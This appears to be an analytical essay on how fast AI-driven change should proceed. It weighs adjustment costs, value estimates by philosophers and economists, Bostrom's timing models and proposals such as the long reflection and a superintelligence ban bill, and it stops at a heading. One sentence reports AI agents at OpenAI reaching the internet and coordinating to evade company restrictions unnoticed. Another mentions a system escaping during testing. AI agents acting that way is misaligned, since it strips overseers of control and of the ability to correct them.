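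They estimated each region's exposure to the new competition based on which industries already employed its people. A town that made furniture faced far more competition than one that processed food. American imports can also rise because Americans want to buy more, so to remove this influence, the researchers predicted each region's exposure from China's sales of the same goods to eight other rich countries. They found that each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. By a conservative estimate, Chinese competition explained a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007.

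Other economists dispute the size of the effect. Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel found that the estimate falls by about half after allowing for manufacturing's general decline in each period. The estimate also comes from comparing regions with one another, so it can't show whether the country as a whole lost. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro estimated that the United States gained about 0.2% overall, mostly because of cheaper goods.

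How long the damage lasted matters most for the adjustment gap. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in 2021 that employment and incomes in the exposed regions were still depressed in 2019, even though the growth in Chinese competition had leveled off around 2010. About 86% of the net loss of manufacturing jobs showed up as fewer people in work, and the rest as moves into other kinds of jobs. If society had closed a tenth of the gap each year, only about 39% of it would have remained after nine years. The actual recovery seems to have been slower.

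Later work with tax and census records, which followed individual workers, helps explain why. Employment in exposed regions did recover after 2010, but mainly because people who had been too young to work when the competition arrived took jobs in health care, education, shops and restaurants. Few of the original factory workers made that move. If regions adjust largely as a new generation reaches working age, *a* is small, and it is hard to see how AI could speed that up.

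This case supports the argument about speed, with one large reservation. The most exposed regions had a bigger change as well as a faster one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of size. American farming offers a rough check. Its share of employment fell from about 40% in 1900 to about 2% in 2000, a far larger change than any China caused. Many farmers suffered, especially in the 1920s and 1930s, but because the change took a century, much of the decline could happen through farmers' children choosing other work. If it had happened ten times faster, most of the people leaving farms would have been farmers in mid-career.

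### Deaths after the Soviet collapse

Russia went through a much more violent change. Between 1990 and 1994, as central planning gave way to markets, male life expectancy fell from about 64 years to under 58. In 2009 David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee blamed the pace of reform. They found that deaths among working-age men rose by about 13% in formerly communist countries that privatized a large share of state firms within two years. Critics reanalyzed the data and found no such effect. Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller attribute much of the rise in Russian deaths to alcohol. Mikhail Gorbachev's anti-drinking campaign had kept many heavy drinkers alive in the late 1980s, and some of them died soon after it ended.

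Poland's experience also makes it hard to blame speed alone. Its government freed most prices and opened the country to trade at the start of 1990, two years before Russia did, and Polish life expectancy was rising again within about two years. Poland had a more effective state than Russia and broader public support for the change. In the model's terms, *a* differs between countries, so the same *v* can be tolerable in one and disastrous in another.

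### How fast things are moving now

The most detailed evidence on the present pace of AI comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

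*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports these conclusions. The researcher Ajeya Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Amodei's essay assumes that AI will help to build better AI, but that experiments, data and human institutions will still limit how fast other sciences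 move.

Doubling the rate at which one company improves its models does not double v, the speed at which people's lives change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

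If they are right, the danger is partly self-limiting, because the same human slowness keeps both a and v small. A hospital that takes ten years to change its procedures will also be slow to adopt whatever it would have to adjust to. This applies only to changes that need the cooperation of the people they affect. Furniture towns did not have to adopt Chinese imports to lose their factories. Likewise, however cautious a call center's managers are about AI, its staff could lose their jobs if customers switch to a cheaper company that uses it.

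In a September survey of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI is developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The question was about AI in general, so the answers don't show how many people would accept a later cure for Alzheimer's in exchange for a slower pace. Some of the people setting the pace are also worried. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

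### Limiting the rate instead of the distance

An alternative to a familiarity penalty is to limit how fast conditions change and leave the destination open. In the model, keeping the gap below some tolerable size G requires

v ≤ a × G

With a = 0.1 and G = 20, conditions may change by up to 2 units a year, twice the normal pace. This limit would not rule out a life without aging or an economy without wages, but it would give people time to live with each stage and revise their rules. Raising a would also allow faster change. Better unemployment insurance, quicker courts or AI advisers might raise it, although MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that human thinking and institutional schedules would still slow decisions. To cancel out a tenfold speed-up, keeping the lasting gap at 10 when v is 10, a would have to rise from 0.1 to 1, which means that society would adjust completely to each year's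 changes by the end of the next.

A limit on how fast the world changes cannot fully replace a limit on how far it changes, because slow changes can also end badly. Intensive chicken farming, for example, grew slowly enough to satisfy a speed limit. Slowness protects people only if they notice what is happening and can still reverse it, and some small steps can't be reversed. A gene drive spreads slowly at first, and by the time it spreads fast enough to break the limit, nobody can recall it.

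Slowing down can also do great harm. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. Suppose AI could cut that number by 95%, in equal yearly steps, over ten years. Spreading the same progress over 20 years would mean about 48 million more deaths from cancer. If all other change slowed down equally, the largest gap in the model would fall from 65 units to 44. Few people would knowingly accept that exchange, and they may not have to, because cancer cures lead to a familiar condition and so add little to the gap. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they object when people treat preserving existing arrangements as a goal in itself, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

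Setting the pace separately for each kind of change would make more sense, with few limits on medicines and tighter ones on replacing workers or giving AI systems authority over people. This would be difficult in practice because the same general-purpose AI may design the medicine and do the worker's job, so slowing its development would delay both. A government that wanted new medicines quickly but wanted workers replaced gradually would have to regulate how people use AI in each industry, and its regulators would have to keep up.

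## How much of AI's possible value lies within familiar conditions

The gains in the cases above are hard to add up because curing cancer and ending factory farming have no common unit. But judging whether a cautious AI gives up too much requires a rough estimate of the share of the possible value it could still deliver. Estimates by philosophers and economists range from most of that value to less than a billionth of it.

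### Common-sense utopia as a test case

MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay for Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, living on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

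Some of this scenario is unfamiliar, since its population is about 12 times today's and nobody has lived in a world where wild animals hardly suffer. But its people lead recognizable lives that most people would want, so the scenario is a generous guess at what an outcome-conservative AI could achieve.

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the value of a future on a scale from 0 to 1. Extinction, with no morally valuable successor to humanity, is 0. A best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1. A near-best future is worth at least 0.9, and a "mostly-great" one at least 0.5. They set the values in between by comparing futures with gambles. For example, if a guaranteed common-sense utopia is exactly as good as a 70% chance of a best feasible future and a 30% chance of extinction, it is worth 0.7.

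Easygoing views hold that many futures come close to the best one, while fussy views hold that very few do. If a fussy view is right, the chance of even a mostly-great future is under about 1% unless people try harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. MacAskill and Moorhouse see the appeal of an easygoing liberalism on which plenty and freedom are nearly enough, but conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

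### One flaw in an otherwise good world

Their first argument is that a single mistake could eliminate most of the value without making anyone discontented. A rich and free society might mistreat its digital minds or ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural. It might also fill the world with blissful minds that have no knowledge or friendship, which would be a disaster if those things matter, or with scholars and friends, which would be an enormous waste if only bliss matters.

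MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of the future is a product of N factors:

value = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

In this model, the value of a future is the product of N factors, each an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average value of the future is 2^−N. With five factors, that average is about 0.03, a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, and fewer than 2% of futures reach 0.24. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth has a value of only about 0.03. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such a future to the life of someone who has everything except freedom from chronic pain.

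The comparison is a good one, but its numbers depend on its assumptions, and the figure of 0.03 is not an estimate of what common-sense utopia is worth. The five factors are unlikely to be independent, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably make fewer mistakes elsewhere too. If all five always took the same value, the average would be 1/6, more than five times 0.03. The model also draws futures at random, whereas people aiming for common-sense utopia would be trying to score well on happiness, freedom and variety. A future that scores 0.9 on all five factors is worth 0.59.

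More seriously, the model omits futures worse than extinction, because no factor can be negative. A civilization that spread suffering across thousands of planets might well be worse. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, because two of them would multiply to a positive number. Including such futures in any model puts more weight on avoiding them, which is an argument for caution.

### Moral views that count galaxies

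The second argument concerns scale. On a linear view, using twice the resources equally well produces twice the value. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a civilization from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would then achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, and common-sense utopia, which stays around one star, would achieve far less.

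On a linear view, even a universe full of merely happy people could fall far short of the best possible outcome. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the best uses of resources to be far better than ordinary good ones, much as a few scientific papers receive most of the citations. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

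On linear views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The gamble is about 180,000 times as valuable as even the ideal society that fills the Milky Way. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this implication can seem fanatical. It is a reason to think that value has an upper limit, but they argue that most views with such a limit are also fussy.

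If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilizations, then humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so such a view is linear in practice.

The limit might instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. One version of this view adds up the good and the bad separately and caps each sum. If the caps are symmetrical and a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the upper cap, then one star system of misery gets halfway to the lower cap. A civilization with 10²² stars would lose half of the achievable value if just one of its star systems were that miserable. Another version subtracts the bad from the good before applying the cap. This version is easygoing, but it implies that a tiny shift in the balance between vast amounts of good and bad could turn a worthless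 future into a near-best one, which MacAskill and Moorhouse find hard to believe.

The version with separate caps on good and bad helps the case for a cautious AI. Suppose x star systems' worth of good adds x/(x + 1) to a future's value, and x star systems' worth of bad subtracts the same amount. A one-star utopia in which 1% goes badly is then worth about 0.49. A civilization of 10²² stars in which 1% goes badly is worth almost nothing, because the good and the bad are both close to their caps. On this view, it is better to stay small than to expand without near-perfect control. A fussy view can therefore rate most futures as poor and a fairly familiar one as good. The finding that most views are fussy does not show that familiar outcomes hold little value.

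### Whether a wonderful world can be a near-total loss

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a world of a hundred billion happy people would be wonderful in absolute terms. Many people will object to calling it a near-total loss, but it scores low only relative to something vastly larger. The low score doesn't mean that the lives of its people are any less good.

The score does matter when someone has to choose between gambles. Anyone who thinks it would be worse to stake common-sense utopia on a 0.001% chance of something better rejects the linear view, because the scale defines value by such comparisons. A defender of the linear view can answer that intuitions ignore how many lives are at stake, since nobody can picture a galaxy full of them. It is hard to see what evidence could settle this. Someone could also take a middle position, agreeing that a gamble has the higher expected value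 but still thinking it wrong to take it on everybody's behalf.

The choice of zero matters too. Extinction is the natural zero if extinction is the danger, but an AI catastrophe might leave people alive in misery. If s is the value of common-sense utopia and c is the value of the catastrophe, then on a scale where the catastrophe counts as 0 its value becomes

s′ = (s − c)/(1 − c)

In an example with invented numbers, MacAskill and Moorhouse assign common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 on a linear view and the worst feasible future a value of −1. Measured from that worst future, common-sense utopia achieves 0.50 of the possible value. Familiar outcomes therefore hold a larger share of the value when the danger is closer to a dystopia.

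In the same example, someone unsure about moral theory might average the value of common-sense utopia across different views. It gets 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views, so the average is 0.533 if they find the three equally likely. But MacAskill and Moorhouse call this way of putting the views on one scale arbitrary, and they think fairer methods give the linear view more influence.

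The paper compares two options to show how much the method matters. The safer one has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The bolder one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Under simple averaging, the bolder option is far worse than extinction, because the worst future has a value of −10,000 on one of the bounded views. With the same probabilities and moral views, a method that compares the views in pairs makes the bolder option much better than the safer one.

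### Riches and years of life in Jones's models

Economists usually start from what people will pay to stay alive. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the growth that AI might bring. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by common estimates, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Let c be a person's consumption as a multiple of that average. One of the utility functions that Jones uses then gives a year of life the value

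u(c) = 7 − 1/c

On a scale where death counts as 0, an average American year as 6, and a year of unlimited wealth as 7, unlimited wealth would improve an average American's year by only a sixth.

By this formula, a year of life is worth 3 units to someone who consumes a quarter of the American average. Raising her consumption to that average would add 3 of the 4 units she could ever gain, so most of the benefit of wealth lies in living standards that people already know. But the formula fails for the very poor. The value of a year falls to zero when consumption is about $5,700 a year, and nearly half of humanity lives on little more than half of that. Their lives are plainly worth living, so the formula is at best a guide to choices in rich countries.

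Jones calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth taking. The answer depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is near 1, each doubling of consumption adds about the same benefit, with practically no ceiling. The formula above uses γ = 2.

| What AI brings if it goes well | γ near 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
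| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In slides on the same trade-off, Jones (2025) says that people need more years to enjoy what they have, rather than a fourth flat-screen television.

The model can also show which gains a cautious AI would lose. For γ = 2, with growth g, death rate m and Jones's other assumptions, total welfare is proportional to

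7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

The following table gives the result as a share of the best case:

| | Lives of 100 years | Lives of 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2% | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Growth of 10% | 0.75 | 1 |

An AI that made everyone rich without extending lifespans would deliver 75% of the value of one that did both, while an AI that doubled lifespans without raising growth would deliver 96%. Giving up extreme wealth therefore loses much less of the value than giving up lives of unprecedented length. Even a world with neither gain has 71% of the value, because the alternative in this calculation is that everybody dies.

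The result assumes that a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risks. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives one reason: people can partly make up for their own deaths by having children who live on, but extinction would kill the children too. The model also leaves out animals, digital minds, and every human good except consumption and length of life.

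Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion about wealth in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that a planner with a realistic aversion to risk may prefer to do without transformative AI, meaning AI that could do all economically valuable work, if the risk of extinction cannot be reduced to zero. This result reverses only if utility is unbounded, so the economists' answer, like the philosophers', depends on whether value has a ceiling.

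### The price of a healthy year

Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, put dollar values on longer and healthier lives. They set the value of a working-age adult's life at $11.5 million, a figure of the kind that government agencies use to judge safety rules, and model how much people would pay for one more year. For an American aged 40:

| Improvement | Value of the first extra year |
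|---|---|
| One more year of life, with health declining as now | $199,000–232,000 |
| One more healthy year, with no change in lifespan | $430,000–473,000 |
| Slower aging that adds one year of life | $334,000 |

The most valuable of these is also the most familiar, since it gives people a healthier old age of ordinary length. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses a similar value of life and finds that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. At that rate, a 40-year-old would accept about a 3% risk of death for the extra year that slower aging brings.

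Scott and colleagues estimate that the value of each extra year from slower aging declines gradually, from $286,000 for the tenth to $190,000 for the thirtieth. By interpolation, thirty extra years are worth about $7.8 million to the 40-year-old, and the first ten about $3.1 million. An AI that added only ten years, bringing the average age at death to about 90, would therefore deliver 40% of the gain. But if the alternative is that everyone dies, the years she could already expect to live also count. They are worth $11.5 million, and adding that to both sums raises the share to 76%.

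Scott and colleagues estimate that slower aging would be worth $38 trillion to the whole United States, including people not yet born, if it added one year to life expectancy, and $367 trillion if it added ten. A second ten-year slowdown in 2050 would be worth $370 trillion, partly because more old people would be alive to benefit. These estimates don't support the idea that further gains become unimportant once people live to 90.

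Later estimates are also large, though they measure different things. *International Gains to Achieving Healthy Longevity* (2023) covers a range of countries and puts the benefit of one more year of life expectancy at 4% to 5% of GDP every year. *Economic impact of biomarker-based aging interventions on healthcare costs and individual value* (Felizzi, 2025) models treatment that controls the pace of aging from age 50. It finds that one person would be willing to pay up to 6.7 million Swiss francs, about 50 times the largest saving in health care costs. Fitt Insider's *The Economics of Longevity* (2026) reports that slowing aging by one year in the United States would be worth $408 billion a year. That is much lower relative to the economy because it counts only extra output, not the value of being alive.

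All the willingness-to-pay figures value whole extra decades of life by extrapolating from choices about small risks. They are hard to reconcile with the surveys in which many people said they did not want to live past 100, even in good health. They also count only the benefit to the person who lives longer, and leave out what a society might lose without generational turnover.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) measures AI's benefits in years of life rather than money. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If AI could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching such an AI would then raise their life expectancy as long as the risk that it killed everyone was below 97%. A cautious AI that gave people 60 more years would deliver only 4% of the best case, even though the calculation leaves out any benefits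 from settling other galaxies or to future generations.

If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the share rises from 4% to 66%, because most of the 1,400 years are too distant to count for much. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that such arithmetic assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he regards it only as one possible component of a fuller moral view.

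### A break-even calculation

These shares can go into a simple comparison. Let an unrestricted AI cause a catastrophe worth 0 with probability p, and otherwise bring a best feasible future worth 1. A restricted AI causes the catastrophe with the lower probability q, and otherwise brings familiar outcomes worth s. Restriction has the higher expected value when

s(1 − q) > 1 − p

Suppose restriction cuts the risk from 20% to 5%. The unrestricted AI's expected value is 0.8. The restricted AI's is 0.855 if s is 0.9, but 0.475 if s is 0.5 and less than 0.01 if s is 0.01. The next table gives the unrestricted risk p above which restriction has the higher expected value.

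| Share of value s | Restricted AI has no risk | Restricted risk of 1% | Restricted risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 10.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50.5% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 99.01% | 99.1% |

The answer varies far more down a column than along a row, so the amount of value the restricted AI can deliver, s, matters much more than how safe it is. Goldilocks' Law doesn't help estimate s, because it implies some gain from limited optimization but doesn't specify its size.

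With the restricted risk at 1%, the estimates above give these results:

| Basis for the estimate | s | Restriction wins if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Scott and colleagues: ten extra years instead of thirty | 0.76 | 25% |
| Jones, γ = 2: fast growth without longer lives | 0.75 | 26% |
| Bostrom: 60 more years instead of 1,400, discounted at 3% | 0.66 | 35% |
| Forethought: simple average of three moral views | 0.53 | 47% |
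| Bostrom: the same years without discounting | 0.04 | 96% |
| Forethought: linear view, one ideal galaxy | 0.00000000005 | Almost 100% |

Some of this spread comes from factual questions, such as how long medicine could keep people alive. But the two rows from Bostrom share every factual assumption and differ only in how much a distant year counts. The gap between the last row and the rest comes from the belief that value grows in proportion to the number of galaxies. Someone with that belief would reject the figure of 0.75 even if we knew more about biology or economics.

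The formula is generous to the unrestricted AI, because it assumes that avoiding catastrophe is enough to reach a best feasible future. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's own argument, a society is unlikely to hit so narrow a target unless it aims for it. If the unrestricted AI brings an average value of u when it avoids catastrophe, the condition becomes

s(1 − q) > u(1 − p)

With s at 0.5, q at 5% and u at 0.6, restriction is the better choice once p exceeds about 21%, but with u at 1, p would have to exceed 52.5%. Delayed benefits would also lower u. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the tasks AI still does badly will hold back its large economic gains but may bring its dangers forward.

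This correction can settle the question for someone who thinks familiar outcomes hold half the value, but it hardly changes the conclusion on a linear view. Even if the unrestricted AI had only a 1% chance of achieving a best feasible future and otherwise achieved nothing, that chance would be worth 200 million times as much as an ideal Milky Way.

Better evidence about the risks could change the decision for people who put s at 0.75 or more, since informed people disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is above 25%. Someone with a linear view would reject a permanent restriction at almost any level of risk, but could accept a temporary one, because the best feasible future would lose very little of its value by starting somewhat later.

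## Taking familiar gains first and deferring radical change

If the best feasible future would lose little by starting later, people may be able to have the familiar gains now and the radical ones afterwards. AI could help them cure diseases and end poverty while they postpone irreversible steps, such as settling other galaxies. Several philosophers and campaigners have proposed versions of this order, but they disagree about how long to wait and whether to build the most powerful AI systems in the meantime.

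### The long reflection and viatopia

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill call their version the long reflection. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) describes three phases. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of extinction or another permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. It then works out what kind of future would be best, and only then tries to achieve it. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects statements about how long the reflection might take. In one interview, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another he suggested perhaps a million years. Ord guessed centuries or more.

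The familiar gains come early in this plan. MacAskill thinks people might fix the worst problems of the present, such as poverty, before the reflection. Ord expects life and progress in most areas to continue during it, much as they did in the Renaissance. He thinks only bold steps that could lock in much of the long-term future would have to wait, such as genetically improving human biology. Before taking such a step, people would need to be confident about what they wanted in broad terms, though they would not need to have finished moral philosophy.

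MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell an obedient and very capable AI to work out what is right and then do it. He would rather have AI systems supply arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while people make the judgments or hand them over very gradually. If some disagreements never end, people could divide the universe, with one part devoted to art and flourishing and another to pure bliss.

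MacAskill has since generalized the idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future", and the long reflection is one candidate. MacAskill compares society's position to that of a teenager who has no idea what career she wants but knows that a good education will keep her options open. His provisional list of what a society would need includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, very low catastrophic risk, and public debate in which better arguments win over time.

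MacAskill contrasts this with solving urgent problems one by one, which he thinks could lead people to pursue quick gains that harm the long term. The warning applies to any plan that takes familiar gains first. Bed nets and vaccines reduce malaria and leave later choices open, but a gene drive that spreads across a continent may limit those choices.

### AI tools in place of superintelligence

The long reflection allows for very powerful AI, as long as people still make the important decisions. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would not build such AI for now. He wants governments to close the "gates" to systems that are simultaneously autonomous, general-purpose and smarter than people. Developers could still build systems with only one or two of these properties, such as a program that predicts protein shapes extremely well and does nothing else. Aguirre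 would enforce this partly by capping computation at 10²⁷ operations to train a system and 10²⁰ operations a second to run it. The chapter *Engineering the future* describes the refusal as lasting "at least for a while".

Whether tools could deliver the familiar gains depends partly on how soon those gains must come. Human researchers developed KJ Muldoon's gene therapy, and two specialized AI systems produced rentosertib. The mathematics tutor in Sierra Leone was general-purpose, but teachers directed it. None of these gains needed superintelligence. Amodei's vision of a century of progress in biology within a decade does seem to need something close to what Aguirre would forbid, because Amodei imagines AI that plans and runs research as a biologist would. If Amodei is right about what such AI could do, tools would still bring the cures, but many patients would die before the cures arrived.

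It is also unclear how much tool AI would improve safety. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a later variant of the long reflection, lists it among the partial solutions that people adopt too optimistically. Developers have also already combined autonomy with generality. According to a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover this. For systems like these, capability is the only one of Aguirre's three properties left to limit.

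### The superintelligence statement and the ban bill

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The statement has no legal force and does not specify who would judge whether its two conditions are met.

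Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they unveiled on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

| Proposal | What people would postpone | What would end the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Irreversible choices about the long-term future | Enough confidence about the broad aim |
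| Aguirre | AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people | Not fixed |
| October 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| Ban bill: pause | Advanced AI development | A working federal regulator with safety rules and model reviews |
| Ban bill: ban | Superintelligence | Nothing, short of a new law |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system that meets either would be illegal. One covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The other covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke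 the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere.

The second definition is very broad, because a system would only have to match people to meet it. Some of today's general-purpose models might qualify, depending on how regulators read "a broad range". If so, the bill would remove tools researchers already use to pursue familiar gains, as well as block systems nobody has built yet.

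The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Some current employees of AI companies support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

### Option value

The main argument for deferral is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. People can usually take a postponed gain later, but they cannot undo an irreversible change that turns out to be a mistake.

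Suppose a radical change has an 80% chance of being good, worth 100, and a 20% chance of being bad, worth −200. If people wait, the good outcome will be worth only 90 because it comes later.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Make the change now, with no way back | 40 |
| Wait, find out whether it is good, then decide | 72 |
| Wait, find out nothing, and make the change anyway | 32 |
| Make the change now, and undo it at a cost of 5 if it is bad | 79 |

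With these invented numbers, waiting is the better choice only if the change is irreversible and people learn something from the delay. If they can easily undo a change, they should try it, since they will learn more from living with it than from thinking about it. The strangest outcomes are a harder case, because Paul's vampire example suggests that reflection alone may reveal little about a life nobody has led. A society could therefore wait for centuries and end up in the third row.

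Lukas Gloor, who studies how to reduce suffering in the long-term future, criticizes a related use of the argument in a passage that MichaelA quotes. Some people say that humanity should concentrate on surviving and leave moral questions to its wiser descendants. Gloor answers that this helps mainly if careful and compassionate thinkers end up in control, and they will avoid most terrible outcomes anyway. He expects most future suffering to come from cases in which events become irreversible before such people have any say. Option value is therefore a good reason to block particular irreversible steps, but a weaker reason to leave every other problem until later.

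### Bostrom's two answers about delay

If a gain is postponed, humanity may still get it later, but the people who die before then will not. Nick Bostrom has analyzed this loss in two papers and reached very different results.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated the loss from delaying space settlement. If each of the 10¹³ stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support ten billion people, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. He still put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. Since one percent of a billion years is ten million years, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

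Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence considers only people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. His simplest model of delay uses the life expectancies given earlier (40 more years, or 1,400 after a successful launch of superintelligence) and assumes that the risk of a launch killing everyone falls each year as safety research advances.

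Suppose the risk of a failed launch starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year then lowers it by two percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so about 2% die who would have lived without the wait. These effects nearly cancel, and the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, and if it starts at 5%, it is best to launch at once.

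Bostrom's method also shows which assumption makes the papers differ. The next table keeps the initial risk at 20%, falling by a tenth a year, and changes only the loss from each year of delay. The third row assumes that a successful launch would remove the other danger.

| Cost of one year's delay | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 2.5% of people now alive die | 8 months |
| 0.25% die, because medicine has cut death rates by 90% | 24 years |
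| A 0.1% chance that some other danger ends humanity | 29 years |
| A billionth of humanity's future | 160 years |

AI is equally dangerous in every row. The first two rows count only the lives of existing people, and the last two count the whole future of humanity, in which one generation's deaths from old age make almost no difference. Bostrom already accepted in his 2003 paper that someone who cares mainly about existing people must balance speed against safety, so he has not simply changed his mind.

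The second row is the best argument for taking familiar gains first. If ordinary medicine kept people alive for longer, they could wait for safer AI and still live to benefit from it. Bostrom likewise argues that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. However, he doubts that death rates would fall so quickly, because new treatments need long trials. The extra delay is also much shorter in his more detailed models, where most safety progress comes soon after a dangerous system exists and people value distant years less than near ones.

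For that reason, Bostrom's advice is nearly the reverse of Aguirre's. He suggests moving quickly until developers have a system capable of superintelligence, then pausing for months or a few years before they deploy it fully, because they will learn most from testing the actual system. The pause would delay the release of superintelligence but not its development, and would help little if the system could escape during testing.

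Bostrom notes that the risk can be read as the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the simple model has an implication few people would accept, which is that killing 97% of humanity would be worthwhile if the other 3% then had lives of 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than the 40 years people have now. The average also hides a conflict of interest between the old and sick, who gain from haste, and the young and healthy, who gain from waiting. People's opinions don't always follow their age, though. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström writes at 58 that he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

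### Enforced consensus and stagnation

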